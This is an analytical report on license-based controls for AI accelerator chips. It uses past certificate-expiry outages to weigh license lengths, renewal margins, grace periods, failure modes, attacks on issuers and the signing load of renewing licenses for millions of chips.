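On 12 August 2008, some servers running VMware's ESX 3.5, software that divides one computer into many virtual machines, refused to start those machines or move them to other servers. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes the fault to a time limit that engineers had mistakenly left active in the released software. eWeek's *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* reports that machines already running shut down, but Lowe (2008), in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, expected them to continue. VMware's notice mentions only failures to start or move machines, which fits Lowe's account. Until a patch was ready, customers could set the server's clock back, but VMware warned that this could break databases and mail servers. It also said that its code had no back door around the license check.

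Ten years later, an expired certificate cut off mobile data for O2, a British phone operator. Ericsson had written the certificate into the software that manages phones' connections, and the software failed when the certificate expired at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in its decision *O2 network outage* (2019) that nobody had warned O2 about the certificate and that O2's tests of new software could not have been expected to find it. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. Companies in about 11 countries were affected, according to Tech Monitor (2018).

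Mozilla, by contrast, knew that its certificate was about to expire. Its Firefox browser loads add-ons only if they carry a valid signature, and nearly all of them depended on one certificate that expired on 4 May 2019. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla had already generated a replacement, but the teams running the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. The Firefox developers had switched off the date check for one kind of certificate and might not have realized that it still applied to another. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the test plan did not cover Firefox's behavior at future dates.

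To fix the outage, Mozilla had to sign a new certificate with a master key that it kept offline. *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes an engineer driving to the secure site where the key was stored. Mozilla delivered the new certificate through a system it normally used for research studies, which did not reach every user. Firefox rechecks add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user, so Mozilla also suppressed rechecking to protect people whose browsers had not yet rechecked since the certificate expired.

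In Cisco's case, the certificate that expired was a root certificate, which a device uses to verify other certificates. It expired on 9 May 2023 and affected routers that link a company's offices. Routers that stayed on kept passing traffic until a timer ran out, but a restarted router could not rejoin the network. Cisco told administrators to connect directly to each restarted router, set its clock back to 5 May, wait for it to reconnect, correct the clock and then upgrade the software.

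Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which stream video and sound to a television or speaker, stopped working in March 2025. Cybersecurity News (2025) traced the failure to a ten-year certificate that expired on 9 March. Google (2025) did not name the cause in its forum updates, but it told owners not to factory-reset their devices. Many already had, and some complained that Google's troubleshooting advice had told them to. Devices that had not been reset could download the fix over the internet, but reset devices also needed a new version of the phone app used for setup.

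On 31 August 2026, Microsoft's email service and several related services began to fail, possibly because a certificate had expired. That cause is inferred from an error message naming an expired certificate, which a reader sent in and Born (2026) quotes in *EX1464935*. Microsoft blamed a fault in a "core authentication configuration", according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down?*.

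| Case | Number affected | Time to repair | Could affected devices receive the fix? | Main account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware, 2008 | Unclear | Temporary patch by the next day, full fix in two days | Yes, customers could install a patch | VMware, eWeek |
| O2, 2018 | 25 million direct customers, plus those of partner brands | Almost 23 hours | Yes, engineers repaired the network equipment | Ofcom |
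| Firefox, 2019 | Millions of users | Under 9 hours to ship, 6 to 12 more to reach most users | Most could, but not very old versions | Mozilla, Saint-Andre and Miller |
| Cisco, 2023 | No published figure | Cisco was still revising its upgrade instructions on 13 May, nearly four days later | A restarted router needed direct access first | Cisco |
| Chromecast, 2025 | No published figure | 5 days, or 11 after a factory reset | Yes if connected, but reset devices had to wait for the app | Google |
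| Microsoft, 2026 | No published figure | Availability above 99 percent after about 43 hours | Yes, Microsoft repaired its own servers | International Business Times Australia |

### How the failures spread and why repairs were slow

Many customers lost service together because their devices shared an expiry date. An issuer can avoid this by renewing chips' licenses on different days, so that a short server failure affects only the chips due for renewal. The 48-hour margin in the earlier Monday example would cover an issuer's outage as long as O2's or Microsoft's, but not one as long as Chromecast's. Staggering renewals does not protect against an error in something every chip shares, such as the license-checking firmware.

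The term "forgotten renewal" overstates the role of forgetfulness. O2 did not know that the certificate existed, VMware did not know that its time limit was still active, and Mozilla misunderstood what its own browser checked, so a calendar reminder would not have prevented any of the three failures. Running the software with its clock set to a future date probably would have prevented them. An issuer could test licensed chips the same way before sale, or deliberately let the licenses on a few chips run out.

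People often restart a device to fix an unexplained fault, but restarting made the problem worse on Cisco's routers, as a factory reset did on Chromecasts. Restarting could also disable licensed chips that lose their allowance at power-off, as in both of Petrie's designs. If the issuer's servers were down, an administrator who restarted a working accelerator to clear an unrelated error might be unable to use it until the servers returned, unless the chip had a spare license in memory.

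The license check should also never block firmware updates, even on a halted chip. Petrie's firmware continues to check for a license after the chip stops computing, but if a bug in the license check caused the halt, a new license might not help, and the operator would have to install corrected firmware.

Windows computers will face a version of this problem in 2027, when certificates that identify Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June. According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026), most devices will get what they need through normal monthly updates, but some Windows versions require action by administrators. Computers that miss the change could stop receiving security fixes (Pogorelec, *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*, 2026) and would then need another way to get the replacement.

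VMware and Cisco told customers they could get around the expiry date by setting the clock back, and Chromecast owners reported that changing the date on their phones let them set up a reset device. A smuggler could do the same to a chip with a dated license, so the designs discussed earlier try to prevent it. A scheme that succeeds also takes away the emergency repair that honest users relied on in three of the six cases. Petrie's licenses contain no dates, so setting the clock back would not help, and only a new license would restart the chip.

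### Renewals that succeed without notice

These six cases cannot show how often renewals fail, because reporters cover outages and not certificates that were replaced on time. Websites alone require a very large number of renewals. TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day*, an opinion piece by an executive of the certificate seller Sectigo, explains that the maximum life of a public website certificate fell from 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026, which doubles the work of renewal.

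An expiry that administrators miss may cause no visible trouble. Two certificates used by Secure Boot on Windows computers expired on 24 and 27 June 2026. *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026), an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, reports that there was no mass outage because computers without the new certificates still started and installed ordinary updates.

Underreporting also creates a bias in the opposite direction, though probably a weaker one. A company whose internal system fails for an hour has no reason to announce it, and public explanations can leave out the cause, as Google's did. Small lapses at single data centers would be especially hard to count.

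Operating licenses need renewal much more often than most of these certificates. The Chromecast certificate lasted ten years, and Mozilla signs a new intermediate certificate only every few years, so the staff who handled the last replacement may have left by the next one. A chip on a weekly license goes through about 260 renewals in five years, so its operator would soon automate the process and notice if it broke. Any one of those renewals could fail, but the rare, unfamiliar tasks, such as changing the signing keys, would mostly remain with the issuer.

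### Deliberate attempts to stop chips

Licensing would also give attackers a new target. A hostile state or a criminal group demanding ransom could stop a company's accelerators without touching them, by keeping licenses from arriving. Petrie's 2025 paper includes among its security goals that nobody should be able to use the security blocks to prevent legitimate use. It lists three attacks on the systems outside the chip:

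| Attack | Petrie's countermeasures | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the signing keys | Encrypted backups in several places, tamper-resistant key storage, guarded sites | Each backup gives a thief another target |
| Stealing the signing keys | Several parties must sign together, tamper-resistant storage, different keys for different batches of chips | Forgery becomes harder, but renewal depends on more parties |
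| Cutting communication | Licenses that last for days, satellite links, storage devices carried by hand | Longer licenses give a smuggler more running time; other delivery routes cost little |

Destroying the private key would do the most lasting damage. In the 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so if every copy of the private key were gone, the chips would stop permanently once they used up their allowances. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could release an update with a new public key, provided that halted chips still accepted updates. Encrypting backups of the private key reduces the danger if they are stolen, but the issuer must then also protect the decryption key, because the backups are useless without it. Using separate private keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a lost key, as it does from a stolen one.

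Retrieving backups from offline storage takes time, as Mozilla found. Its engineers also produced a few certificates that were not quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. An issuer should practice recovering its keys while its chips still have plenty of allowance left.

Requiring several signatures protects against theft, but the same rule can make renewals less reliable. If any m of n parties must sign, a thief needs m keys, while renewals stop when n − m + 1 parties cannot or will not sign. Suppose, as an invented example, that each party is out of action 1 percent of the time, independently of the others:

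| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Absent signers that block renewal | Share of time renewal is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |

Adding signers can improve both figures. Requiring three of five signatures is far more reliable than requiring three of three, and a thief must still steal three keys, though with more to choose from. The percentages assume that signers fail independently, so they would be much too optimistic if all the signers used the same cloud provider or if their governments had agreed to refuse together.

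An attacker who floods the issuer's servers with traffic or cuts the cables stops a chip only if the disruption outlasts the chip's allowance. Petrie suggests delivering licenses by satellite link or courier, which gets around a cut cable without weakening the check, because the chip accepts only genuine licenses however they arrive. Issuing longer licenses is simpler, but it lets diverted chips keep running longer by the same amount.

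The danger continues after the servers return. On 12 November 2026, a software defect unrelated to any expiry brought down Microsoft's email and other services. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's gateway servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point. In ABC Audio's *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), a Microsoft executive explained that recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the servers that came back. An issuer returning after several days could face the same rush from operators whose chips' licenses had almost run out. It could limit the rush by answering the most urgent requests first, but it would still need to check for diverted chips, because skipping those checks to clear the backlog would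 give smuggling networks a reason to cause an outage.

Protections against tampering can also harm honest users. Petrie suggests that a block reset its allowance when a detector senses a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance that attackers use to make circuits skip a check. Someone with access to a data center's power supply might be able to trigger those detectors deliberately, and a faulty power supply might also trigger them.

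The issuer can wrongly withhold licenses because of a mistyped serial number, a commercial dispute or political pressure. Of Petrie's countermeasures, only the requirement for several signers addresses this, and only partly, because enough signers could still agree to stop a chip for any reason.

A right of appeal would help honest customers, but either rule for renewing licenses during an appeal has a drawback. If the issuer had to keep renewing during a 30-day appeal, a smuggler who appealed would gain 30 days of computing. If it could stop renewing at once, a wrongly accused company would be unable to use its chips until it won. The issuer could shorten this delay by giving its reason when it refuses a renewal, so that the customer can correct an error such as a wrong serial number the same day.

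### Stopping or continuing when the check fails

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when it cannot complete an authorization check, and fail-open if it keeps running. Ericsson's software failed closed, which seriously affected O2's customers. The Windows computers that kept starting after June 2026 failed open, but Centrum.cz notes that computers without the new certificates will miss future protections against malicious software that loads before Windows. Designers sometimes loosen a check after it causes a failure. Cisco installs an identity certificate in some routers during manufacture and cannot replace it afterward. According to its notes, the remedy when that certificate expires is to ignore the expiration date.

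The argument for failing closed is that if a chip kept running without an answer from the issuer, a smuggler could defeat the scheme by unplugging a cable. A chip could in principle make an exception for real outages, but it would need proof of the outage, or a smuggler could use the exception too. A signed message from a trusted party would serve as proof, but that message would itself be a license and might also fail to arrive.

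Supporters of fail-open can point to the six outages. Nobody has reported that an attacker caused any of them, so stopping the devices protected hardly anyone and harmed legitimate customers. Suppose an issuer licenses 1 million chips and smugglers hold 10,000 of them. If a failure stops every chip for one day, honest users lose 990,000 chip-days, as much computing as the scheme would deny the smugglers in 99 days. A regulator who considers a day of smuggled computing a hundred times as harmful as a lost day of honest computing would accept this loss. One who considers it ten times as harmful would accept such failures only if they happened less often than about once every 10 days.

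Between failing open and halting, a chip could slow down, or keep running for a limited time and then stop, much as IBM's emergency mainframe capacity does. The designer would then at least limit how much a smuggler could gain.

The choice is hardest for users who cannot wait for a repair. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that the 2018 failure affected some NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain, and the timetable service of London's transport authority. These organizations could be harmed by Ericsson's certificate without knowing about it. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI to prioritize emergency scans may rent the computing from a cloud company without anyone at the hospital knowing that the chips need licenses. If the chips stopped, doctors could still read the scans, but more slowly and perhaps at night with few staff.

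A power grid operator that uses AI to forecast demand could presumably fall back on older methods, but its license could lapse during a storm, when accurate forecasts matter most and communications may already be down. Armed forces would face the greatest risk of deliberate interference. An enemy would have a strong reason to attack the license issuer at the start of a war, and a government that bought foreign accelerators would depend on another state to keep signing its licenses. Military users are also among the least willing to regularly send outsiders information about their chips.

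Exempting such users from licensing would protect them, but it would make their chips the most attractive to steal or resell. The exemption would be easier to police for a hospital with a few dozen accelerators than for an army with tens of thousands, and some of the governments asking for it might be those the licenses are meant to restrain. Critical users could instead remain under licensing but be required to prepare for a lapse, with licenses stored in advance, spare chips under a different issuer's keys, or a tested way of working without AI. Ofcom took a similar approach after the O2 failure. It still allows phone companies to buy software that contains certificates, but now asks them how they manage expiry and expects them to get assurances from their suppliers.

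## Choosing the license length, the renewal margin and the grace period

An issuer can protect honest customers from outages by leaving more running time on their chips, but a diverted chip then gets the same extra time. Three numbers determine how much running time a chip has left. The license length, D, is the number of days each license adds. The renewal margin, m, is the number of days left when the operator loads the next license. The grace period, G, is the number of extra days a chip runs after its licenses expire.

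### How long a chip runs without a renewal

If a chip runs around the clock and its operator always renews on schedule, the chip has m + D days of licensed running time just after each renewal. This falls to m days just before the next renewal.

An outage does the most harm if it begins just as a license is due. The chip then has m days left plus the grace period, so it always survives an outage of

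m + G days

A smuggler gains most if the issuer stops signing just after a renewal. The longest residual running time is therefore

m + D + G days

If the issuer's decision is equally likely to fall at any point between two renewals, half of the latest license is left on average, on top of the margin. The average residual running time is

m + D/2 + G days

The longest residual running time exceeds the guaranteed outage by D. Better engineering cannot make it the shorter of the two, because a chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal to renew. An issuer that wants every diverted chip to stop within a week therefore cannot also promise honest customers that their chips will keep running for a week without renewals.

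The table applies the formulas to three settings, with all values in days. The top row is the Monday example from the beginning, with its 48-hour margin.

| D | m | G | Outage always survived | Longest residual running time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 7 | 22 | 52 | 37 |

The license length matters much more to the smuggler than to the guarantee. If the margin and grace period together stay at 10 days, changing D alone gives:

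| License length | Renewals per year | Longest residual running time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 11 days | 10.5 days |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 days | 13.5 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 40 days | 25 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 100 days | 55 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly licenses cuts the longest residual running time by 23 days and adds 40 renewals a year. Moving from weekly to daily licenses cuts it by only six more days and adds 313 renewals.

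Long licenses, including the several-day ones that Petrie recommends, protect operators reliably only if operators renew early. If an operator loads each 30-day license only when the previous one has run out, a one-hour outage at renewal stops the chip. A long license does help a chip that is partway through it when an outage begins, but it helps little when a company is training a model on thousands of chips with different renewal dates, because the job stops when the first license expires.

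A day of grace and a day of margin add equally to both the guaranteed outage and the residual running time. But the chip can behave differently during the grace period, for example by warning the operator or slowing down. At a tenth of the chip's normal speed, a smuggler would get only 0.3 days' worth of computing from three days of grace. The chip should also subtract any grace days it has used from the next license. Otherwise, an operator who always renewed at the last moment would get 10 days of running from each seven-day license.

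### How much margin real outages would need

Repairs in the six outages described earlier took from less than a day to 11 days. A two-day margin would have covered four of them, VMware's only barely, but not the Cisco or Chromecast outages. The 10-day guarantee would have covered everything except the Chromecasts that their owners had reset, which took 11 days to fix. The 22-day guarantee would have covered all six outages.

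These repair times are only a rough guide to what an issuer would need. In most of the six cases, the expiry itself was the fault, so engineers began work after customers had lost service. An issuer with a seven-day margin could notice failing renewals a week before the first chip's license ran out, if someone was monitoring them. But a margin does not help if the fault is in the chip's own license check and halts the chip at once. It also does little in a power cut if the chip loses its allowance at power-off.

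In a hypothetical example, an issuer licenses 1 million chips with the middle setting in the first table (D = 7, m = 7, G = 3), spreads their renewals evenly over the week and cuts off 10,000 diverted chips a year. An 11-day outage would stop the roughly 143,000 chips due for renewal on its first day for an average of half a day each, so honest customers would lose about 71,000 chip-days. An eighth day of margin would prevent this loss but give smugglers 10,000 more chip-days every year.

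If the regulator considers a day of use by a smuggled chip as harmful as a day of use lost by an honest user's chip, the extra day is worth having when such outages happen more often than about once in seven years. If it considers the smuggled chip's day ten times as harmful, the outages would have to happen more than once a year.

The renewal margin can also be smaller if a chip can still do some computation after its license lapses, as with the baseline of permitted computations in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

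### Licenses held in reserve

Each unused license a customer holds for a chip adds D days to both the guaranteed outage and the residual running time. Three weekly licenses in reserve raise the guaranteed outage from 10 to 31 days, but they also raise the longest time a diverted chip can keep running from 17 to 38 days. With three monthly licenses, the guaranteed outage rises from 22 to 112 days and the longest residual running time from 52 to 142.

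The customer in the earlier example who ran chips half the time and saved 26 weekly licenses could keep a chip running for up to

17 + 26 × 7 = 199 days

after non-renewal, if the chip accepted them all. The attestation that Petrie proposes is meant to prevent this. He doesn't set a size for the reserve an honest owner may keep, but says that the issuer should be able to keep the burden on owners low and still halt chips in an emergency.

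Expiry dates limit hoarding, but they don't stop a customer from using licenses the issuer has already signed for future weeks. If an issuer signs 12 dated weekly licenses at once to save work, the customer can run its chips for 12 weeks, whatever the issuer learns in the meantime.

### The lengths that designers have chosen

Most license lengths in Petrie's papers are assumptions for hardware calculations, not recommendations. The sample license in his firmware paper lasts about a week at a typical clock speed. His 2025 paper assumes daily licenses for the security blocks that record each license in antifuses. Five years of daily licenses use about 1,825 of the 2,000 bits he allows, leaving about 175 for the extra licenses that restarts require.

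Daily licenses are compatible with his advice to leave several days for repairs, because a security block adds each new license to its remaining allowance. An issuer could build up a seven-day margin and then send a one-day license every day. The chip could always keep running through a seven-day outage, and it would run for at most eight days after the issuer stopped renewing. After a restart, though, the issuer would have to supply the whole margin again.

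For the blocks that use no cryptography, Petrie chose monthly licenses because each license reveals 50 bits of the secret that the block shares with the issuer. Monthly renewal takes 60 licenses in five years, and his allowance of about 100 leaves room for restarts. Daily renewal would reveal up to

1,825 × 50 = 91,250 bits

To keep half the secret hidden, each block would need about 182,500 secret bits instead of 10,000. Monthly licenses for these blocks need not let a smuggler run the chip for longer if it also has blocks with daily licenses, because the daily licenses would expire first. The longer license would matter only if an attacker had broken the cryptography in the other blocks.

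Scarce fuse memory also forces licenses to be longer. In the earlier fuse table, the shortest license was 18 days for a chip with 100 spare bits and about half a year for one with 10. With a seven-day margin and no grace period, both chips can run through a seven-day outage, but the longest residual running time is 25 days for the first and 190 days for the second. An issuer that can't shorten the license can still keep the margin small.

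*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a license for a fixed number of operations or amount of clock time, with an expiry. To renew it, the customer might have to report what the chips are doing, prove where they are, or show that they comply with built-in limits. In that case, the license length also sets how often the customer has to do this.

If every renewal requires reliable proof of location, the limit on how long a diverted chip can keep running starts when the chip is moved. A chip that leaves its approved site just after a renewal fails its next check D days later. It then has m days left on its license plus a grace period of G days, so it stops at most D + m + G days after it was moved. Without a location check, the limit starts only when the issuer learns of the diversion, which could be months later.

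### Leases that last for one check

Of these proposals, 5G CATS has the shortest licenses, called leases. Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University described this radio location check in November 2026.

To check a chip, the regulator or its agent sends it a message at a random time through a private 5G cell at the approved site. A telecom company runs the cell, so the chip's owner doesn't control it. A radio in the same package as the GPU sends back an encrypted reply containing the check's number and the identities of the chip and the cell. If the reply is genuine, names the right cell and arrives in time, the chip receives a new lease and can compute until that lease expires.

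The time limit is meant to catch relays. A smuggler could move the chip to a forbidden country and pass its messages over optical fiber to the approved cell, but each kilometer of fiber adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. In the simulations, the fastest honest reply took 3.11 milliseconds. Rajaraman and colleagues set the limit at 5.72 milliseconds, which 99.9 percent of honest replies met. A relay could therefore add about 260 kilometers of fiber to the fastest reply and still meet the limit. In simulation, the checks rejected 1 percent of replies relayed over 50 kilometers, 27 percent over 150 kilometers and all of them at 300 kilometers or more.

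One honest reply in a thousand therefore arrives too late. PowerCATS, an earlier scheme partly by the same researchers, timed messages sent over the power line and treated a late reply as proof of diversion. It then overwrote the chip's key, so the chip could never again decrypt the code it needs to start. As described earlier, this rule locked about half of the honest chips in simulation. Under 5G CATS, the chip keeps its keys, halts when its current lease expires, and resumes once it passes a check.

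Suspension alone would be too lenient toward a smuggler just across a border, whose relay might fail only a few checks and compute between them. The scheme therefore flags any chip that misses 9 or more of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip misses one on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of nine or more is approximately

(1/e) × (1/9! + 1/10! + 1/11! + ...) ≈ 0.0000011

or about one in a million. In the simulated data, no honest chip missed more than four. The rule flagged 14 of 20 chips that used a 50-kilometer relay, and all 20 at 100 kilometers, typically after about 374 checks. From 300 kilometers, it flagged every chip within nine checks.

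Even that error rate could produce regular false alarms in a large fleet. If 100,000 honest chips each took one check a minute, they would complete about 53 million sets of 1,000 checks in a year, and about 60 of those sets would trigger a flag. The true number would be higher because the 1,000-check window moves forward one check at a time, which gives each chip more chances to reach nine. It would be higher still if a congested cell delayed several replies in a row. Rajaraman and colleagues concede that 20 simulated chips cannot establish a real false-alarm rate. They leave the scheme's operator to decide how to respond to a flag.

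They also leave the lease length open, though they tested only leases that last for one check. That would be too short for a large training job, because a single late reply among its thousands of chips could stop it. Longer leases would tolerate a few late replies in a row. The table assumes one check a minute and independent delays:

| Lease length | Late replies in a row that halt a chip | Expected halts per year among 10,000 chips |
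|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | About 5 million |
| 2 minutes | 2 | About 5,300 |
| 3 minutes | 3 | About 5 |
| 4 minutes | 4 | About one in 190 years |

In the model, a four-minute lease renewed every minute has D = 1 minute, m = 3 minutes and no grace period. It handles chance delays well, but if the cell, the fiber link or the issuer's server failed for more than four minutes, every chip at the site would stop. All six outages described earlier lasted much longer than that.

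Rajaraman and colleagues built no hardware, and they tested different parts of the scheme to different degrees:

| Part of 5G CATS | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reply times and detection of relays | Simulated, with one chip per cell, a clear line of sight and no other traffic |
| Leases and the nine-miss rule | Replayed on the simulated reply times, with the time limit fitted to the same data |
| Comparing the chip's reported cell with the telecom company's records | Specified only |
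| Two 5G features that would shorten the wait before a reply | Specified, but missing from the simulator |
| Signed key exchange that resists quantum computers | Specified; the simulation used a simpler, unsigned exchange |
| A tamper-resistant package for the GPU, radio and off-switch | Assumed |
| One cell serving hundreds or thousands of chips | Assumed |

These times are not necessarily upper or lower limits for a real cell, because the missing 5G features would probably make real replies faster, while traffic from other chips would make them slower. In a typical traced exchange, the wait for permission to transmit took 2.27 of the 3.65 milliseconds.

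### Whether trusted customers should get longer licenses

Several proposals would treat customers differently. O'Gara and colleagues see licensing partly as a way to deal with "less trusted actors". CNAS would start with exports to places where diversion is likely, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let authorities approve or refuse each renewal based on current risk, legal status or compliance with safety rules. By the same reasoning, an issuer could give a well-known cloud company monthly licenses and an unfamiliar reseller weekly ones. The cloud company is less likely to smuggle chips, and it probably serves many customers who would suffer from a false lapse.

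The weakness of this approach is that smugglers try to look like trusted customers. Rajaraman and colleagues cite the arrest in October 2026 of the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. An issuer sorting customers by location would probably have put this company in the low-risk group. With 30-day licenses, a 15-day margin and seven days of grace, chips diverted by such a company could run for up to 52 days after the issuer found out. The same limit would apply to chips stolen from an honest company.

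Long licenses for trusted customers would also slow a general halt. According to Petrie's firmware paper, large companies own most AI chips and can handle the reporting that licensing requires. These companies could easily automate weekly renewals, so they would gain little from monthly ones, and the longer licenses would let a large share of the world's chips keep running longer after a halt was ordered.

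These customers mostly need protection from outages, and a longer margin provides it while weakening enforcement less. With weekly licenses, a 21-day margin and three days of grace, a chip can always run for 24 days without renewal, and for at most 31. With the monthly setting, those figures are 22 and 52 days. The weekly setting is better on both counts but requires 52 renewals a year instead of 12.

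Longer licenses make more sense where each renewal takes human work and the customer has few chips. A university laboratory with 40 accelerators might have nobody to maintain an automatic renewal system, and extra running time on 40 diverted chips would matter little to a regulator worried about large training runs. However, the issuer cannot shorten a license it has already signed, so a customer that loses the issuer's trust would keep the running time left on its chips.

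## Renewing licenses for millions of chips

With weekly licenses, the issuer has to decide whether to renew each chip's license 52 times a year for as long as the chip is in service. Nearly all of these decisions will be the same as the week before. The hard part is finding the few chips whose circumstances have changed, and doing it before their licenses run out.

### One renewal from request to record

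Take an invented cloud company with 10,000 accelerators in one building, weekly licenses and a seven-day margin. Petrie's firmware paper outlines how the owner, the regulator and the manufacturer would handle a renewal, and the issuer would have to work out the rest. It might go like this:

1. **Request.** The company's software collects the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the issuer. Petrie thinks an email or a web portal would do. The issuer could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
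2. **Register check.** The issuer's software looks up each number in a register of chips and owners. It checks that the company is the registered holder, that nobody has reported the chip stolen or scrapped, and that the chip has not already had this week's license.
3. **Decision.** If everything matches, the software approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a person, who has seven days before the chips stop.
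4. **Signature.** A tamper-resistant signing device signs 10,000 licenses, one for each chip. If the scheme requires several signers, each of them repeats this step.
5. **Delivery.** The company receives the licenses and loads them. A thief who intercepts them gains nothing, since each works on only one chip.
6. **Record.** The issuer stores each chip's number, the license number, the allowance and the grounds for approval. It then compares the total with the signing device's own count. If the device has signed 10,004 licenses and the record shows 10,000, someone has made four in secret.

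### Who decides and who delivers

The manufacturer could do all six steps, since it already has update servers and knows the identity of every chip it has made. But Petrie would not let it decide who gets a license, because it may have a conflict of interest. His example is a manufacturer that wants to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Sales are probably a stronger motive, because refusing a customer could lose the manufacturer future orders.

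If manufacturers issued the licenses, some would be licensing themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has computing capacity equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, which Google designs, so Google would decide on its own renewals for about a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity.

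A regulator that distributed licenses itself would have to run a service that thousands of data centers depend on every week. Petrie therefore proposes that the regulator review owners' applications and sign the licenses, and that the manufacturer distribute them from its existing servers. The manufacturer cannot approve anyone by accident because it does not hold the signing key, and the regulator has little infrastructure to maintain.

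The split still leaves the manufacturer some influence. It could have an outage or deliberately withhold licenses, so the regulator should offer a second way to download them. The manufacturer also writes the firmware that checks the licenses. Petrie wants independent auditors and researchers to examine the design, since a manufacturer may care more about keeping costs low and not disrupting customers than about security.

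### The signing load

One license a week for each of a million chips comes to

1,000,000 ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.7 signatures per second

The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design need far more, because every block gets its own license. With 1,000 blocks on each chip and two licenses a day for each block, a million chips need

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion signatures a day

or about 23,000 a second. At 10,000 blocks per chip, the figure is ten times higher.

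The number of AI chips is well above a million. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million in data centers. That figure seems to measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. It matches the total implied if Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of all capacity.

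The number of physical chips can be higher or lower than that. The entries in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* for the third quarter of 2024 add up to about 2.25 million chips with the capacity of only 1.36 million H100s. Newer chips are more powerful, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, equal to 2 million H100s. Twenty million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the physical count only to within an order of magnitude.

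It may also be out of date. Epoch AI's ownership estimates appear to describe the end of 2025, and a stock that doubles every nine months would have reached about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Satariano and colleagues report a pace that leads to about 200 million by the end of 2028. An issuer that only enforced export controls would have fewer chips to license. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, which leaves about 5.6 million of the 20 million elsewhere. The table treats each H100-equivalent as one chip:

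| Chips under license | Signatures per second, one license per chip per week | Signatures per second, 1,000 security blocks per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.7 | 23,000 |
| 5.6 million (outside the United States) | 9 | 130,000 |
| 20 million | 33 | 463,000 |
| 50 million | 83 | 1.2 million |
| 200 million | 331 | 4.6 million |

One core of a modern server processor can produce tens of thousands of ECDSA signatures a second, so signing the weekly licenses would take little computing at any of these sizes. The security blocks would need more equipment, about 47 tamper-resistant signing devices plus spares for 20 million chips, assuming each device produces 10,000 signatures a second. At 64 bytes per signature, the issuer would send out about 2.6 terabytes a day, which is a modest volume.

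An issuer could cut this load by covering many requests with one signature, as in Roughtime, the time protocol described earlier. If one signature covered all 1,000 blocks on a chip, 20 million chips would need only 463 signatures a second. Each block would have to check about ten extra hashes, short digests that tie its nonce to the shared signature. Every block would need a hashing circuit, and licenses would be about six times as long.

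### Spreading out the expiry dates

These rates assume that renewals arrive evenly through the week. If 20 million weekly licenses all came due on Monday morning and owners requested renewals within an hour, the issuer would receive about 5,600 requests a second instead of 33. The signing devices could probably handle that rate, but reviewers would get a week's worth of doubtful cases at once. The simplest remedy is to assign each group of chips its own renewal day, avoiding weekends and holidays if reviewers don't work then.

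A training job that needs 10,000 chips stops when the first license lapses, so its operator would rather track one expiry date than five. All the chips in a job should therefore share an expiry date, and different jobs should have different dates. Owners move chips between jobs, so they would need to be able to change which chips share a date.

Staggering renewals does not help when a site restarts after a power cut, because every security block starts with an allowance of zero. A site with 100,000 chips would request 100 million signatures at once. An issuer with spare capacity for 500,000 signatures a second would need more than three minutes to produce them.

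### A register of chips and owners

The register check works only if a register exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, while only three include firmware-based licensing.

Koopmanschap and Barten also used Epoch AI's estimates to show how much can be learned from public information. Of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million can be linked to the company that owns them, 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Researchers have matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular facilities. The ownership figures come from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports, and the facility matches come from permits, company documents and satellite images, but these sources can't replace a list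 of serial numbers.

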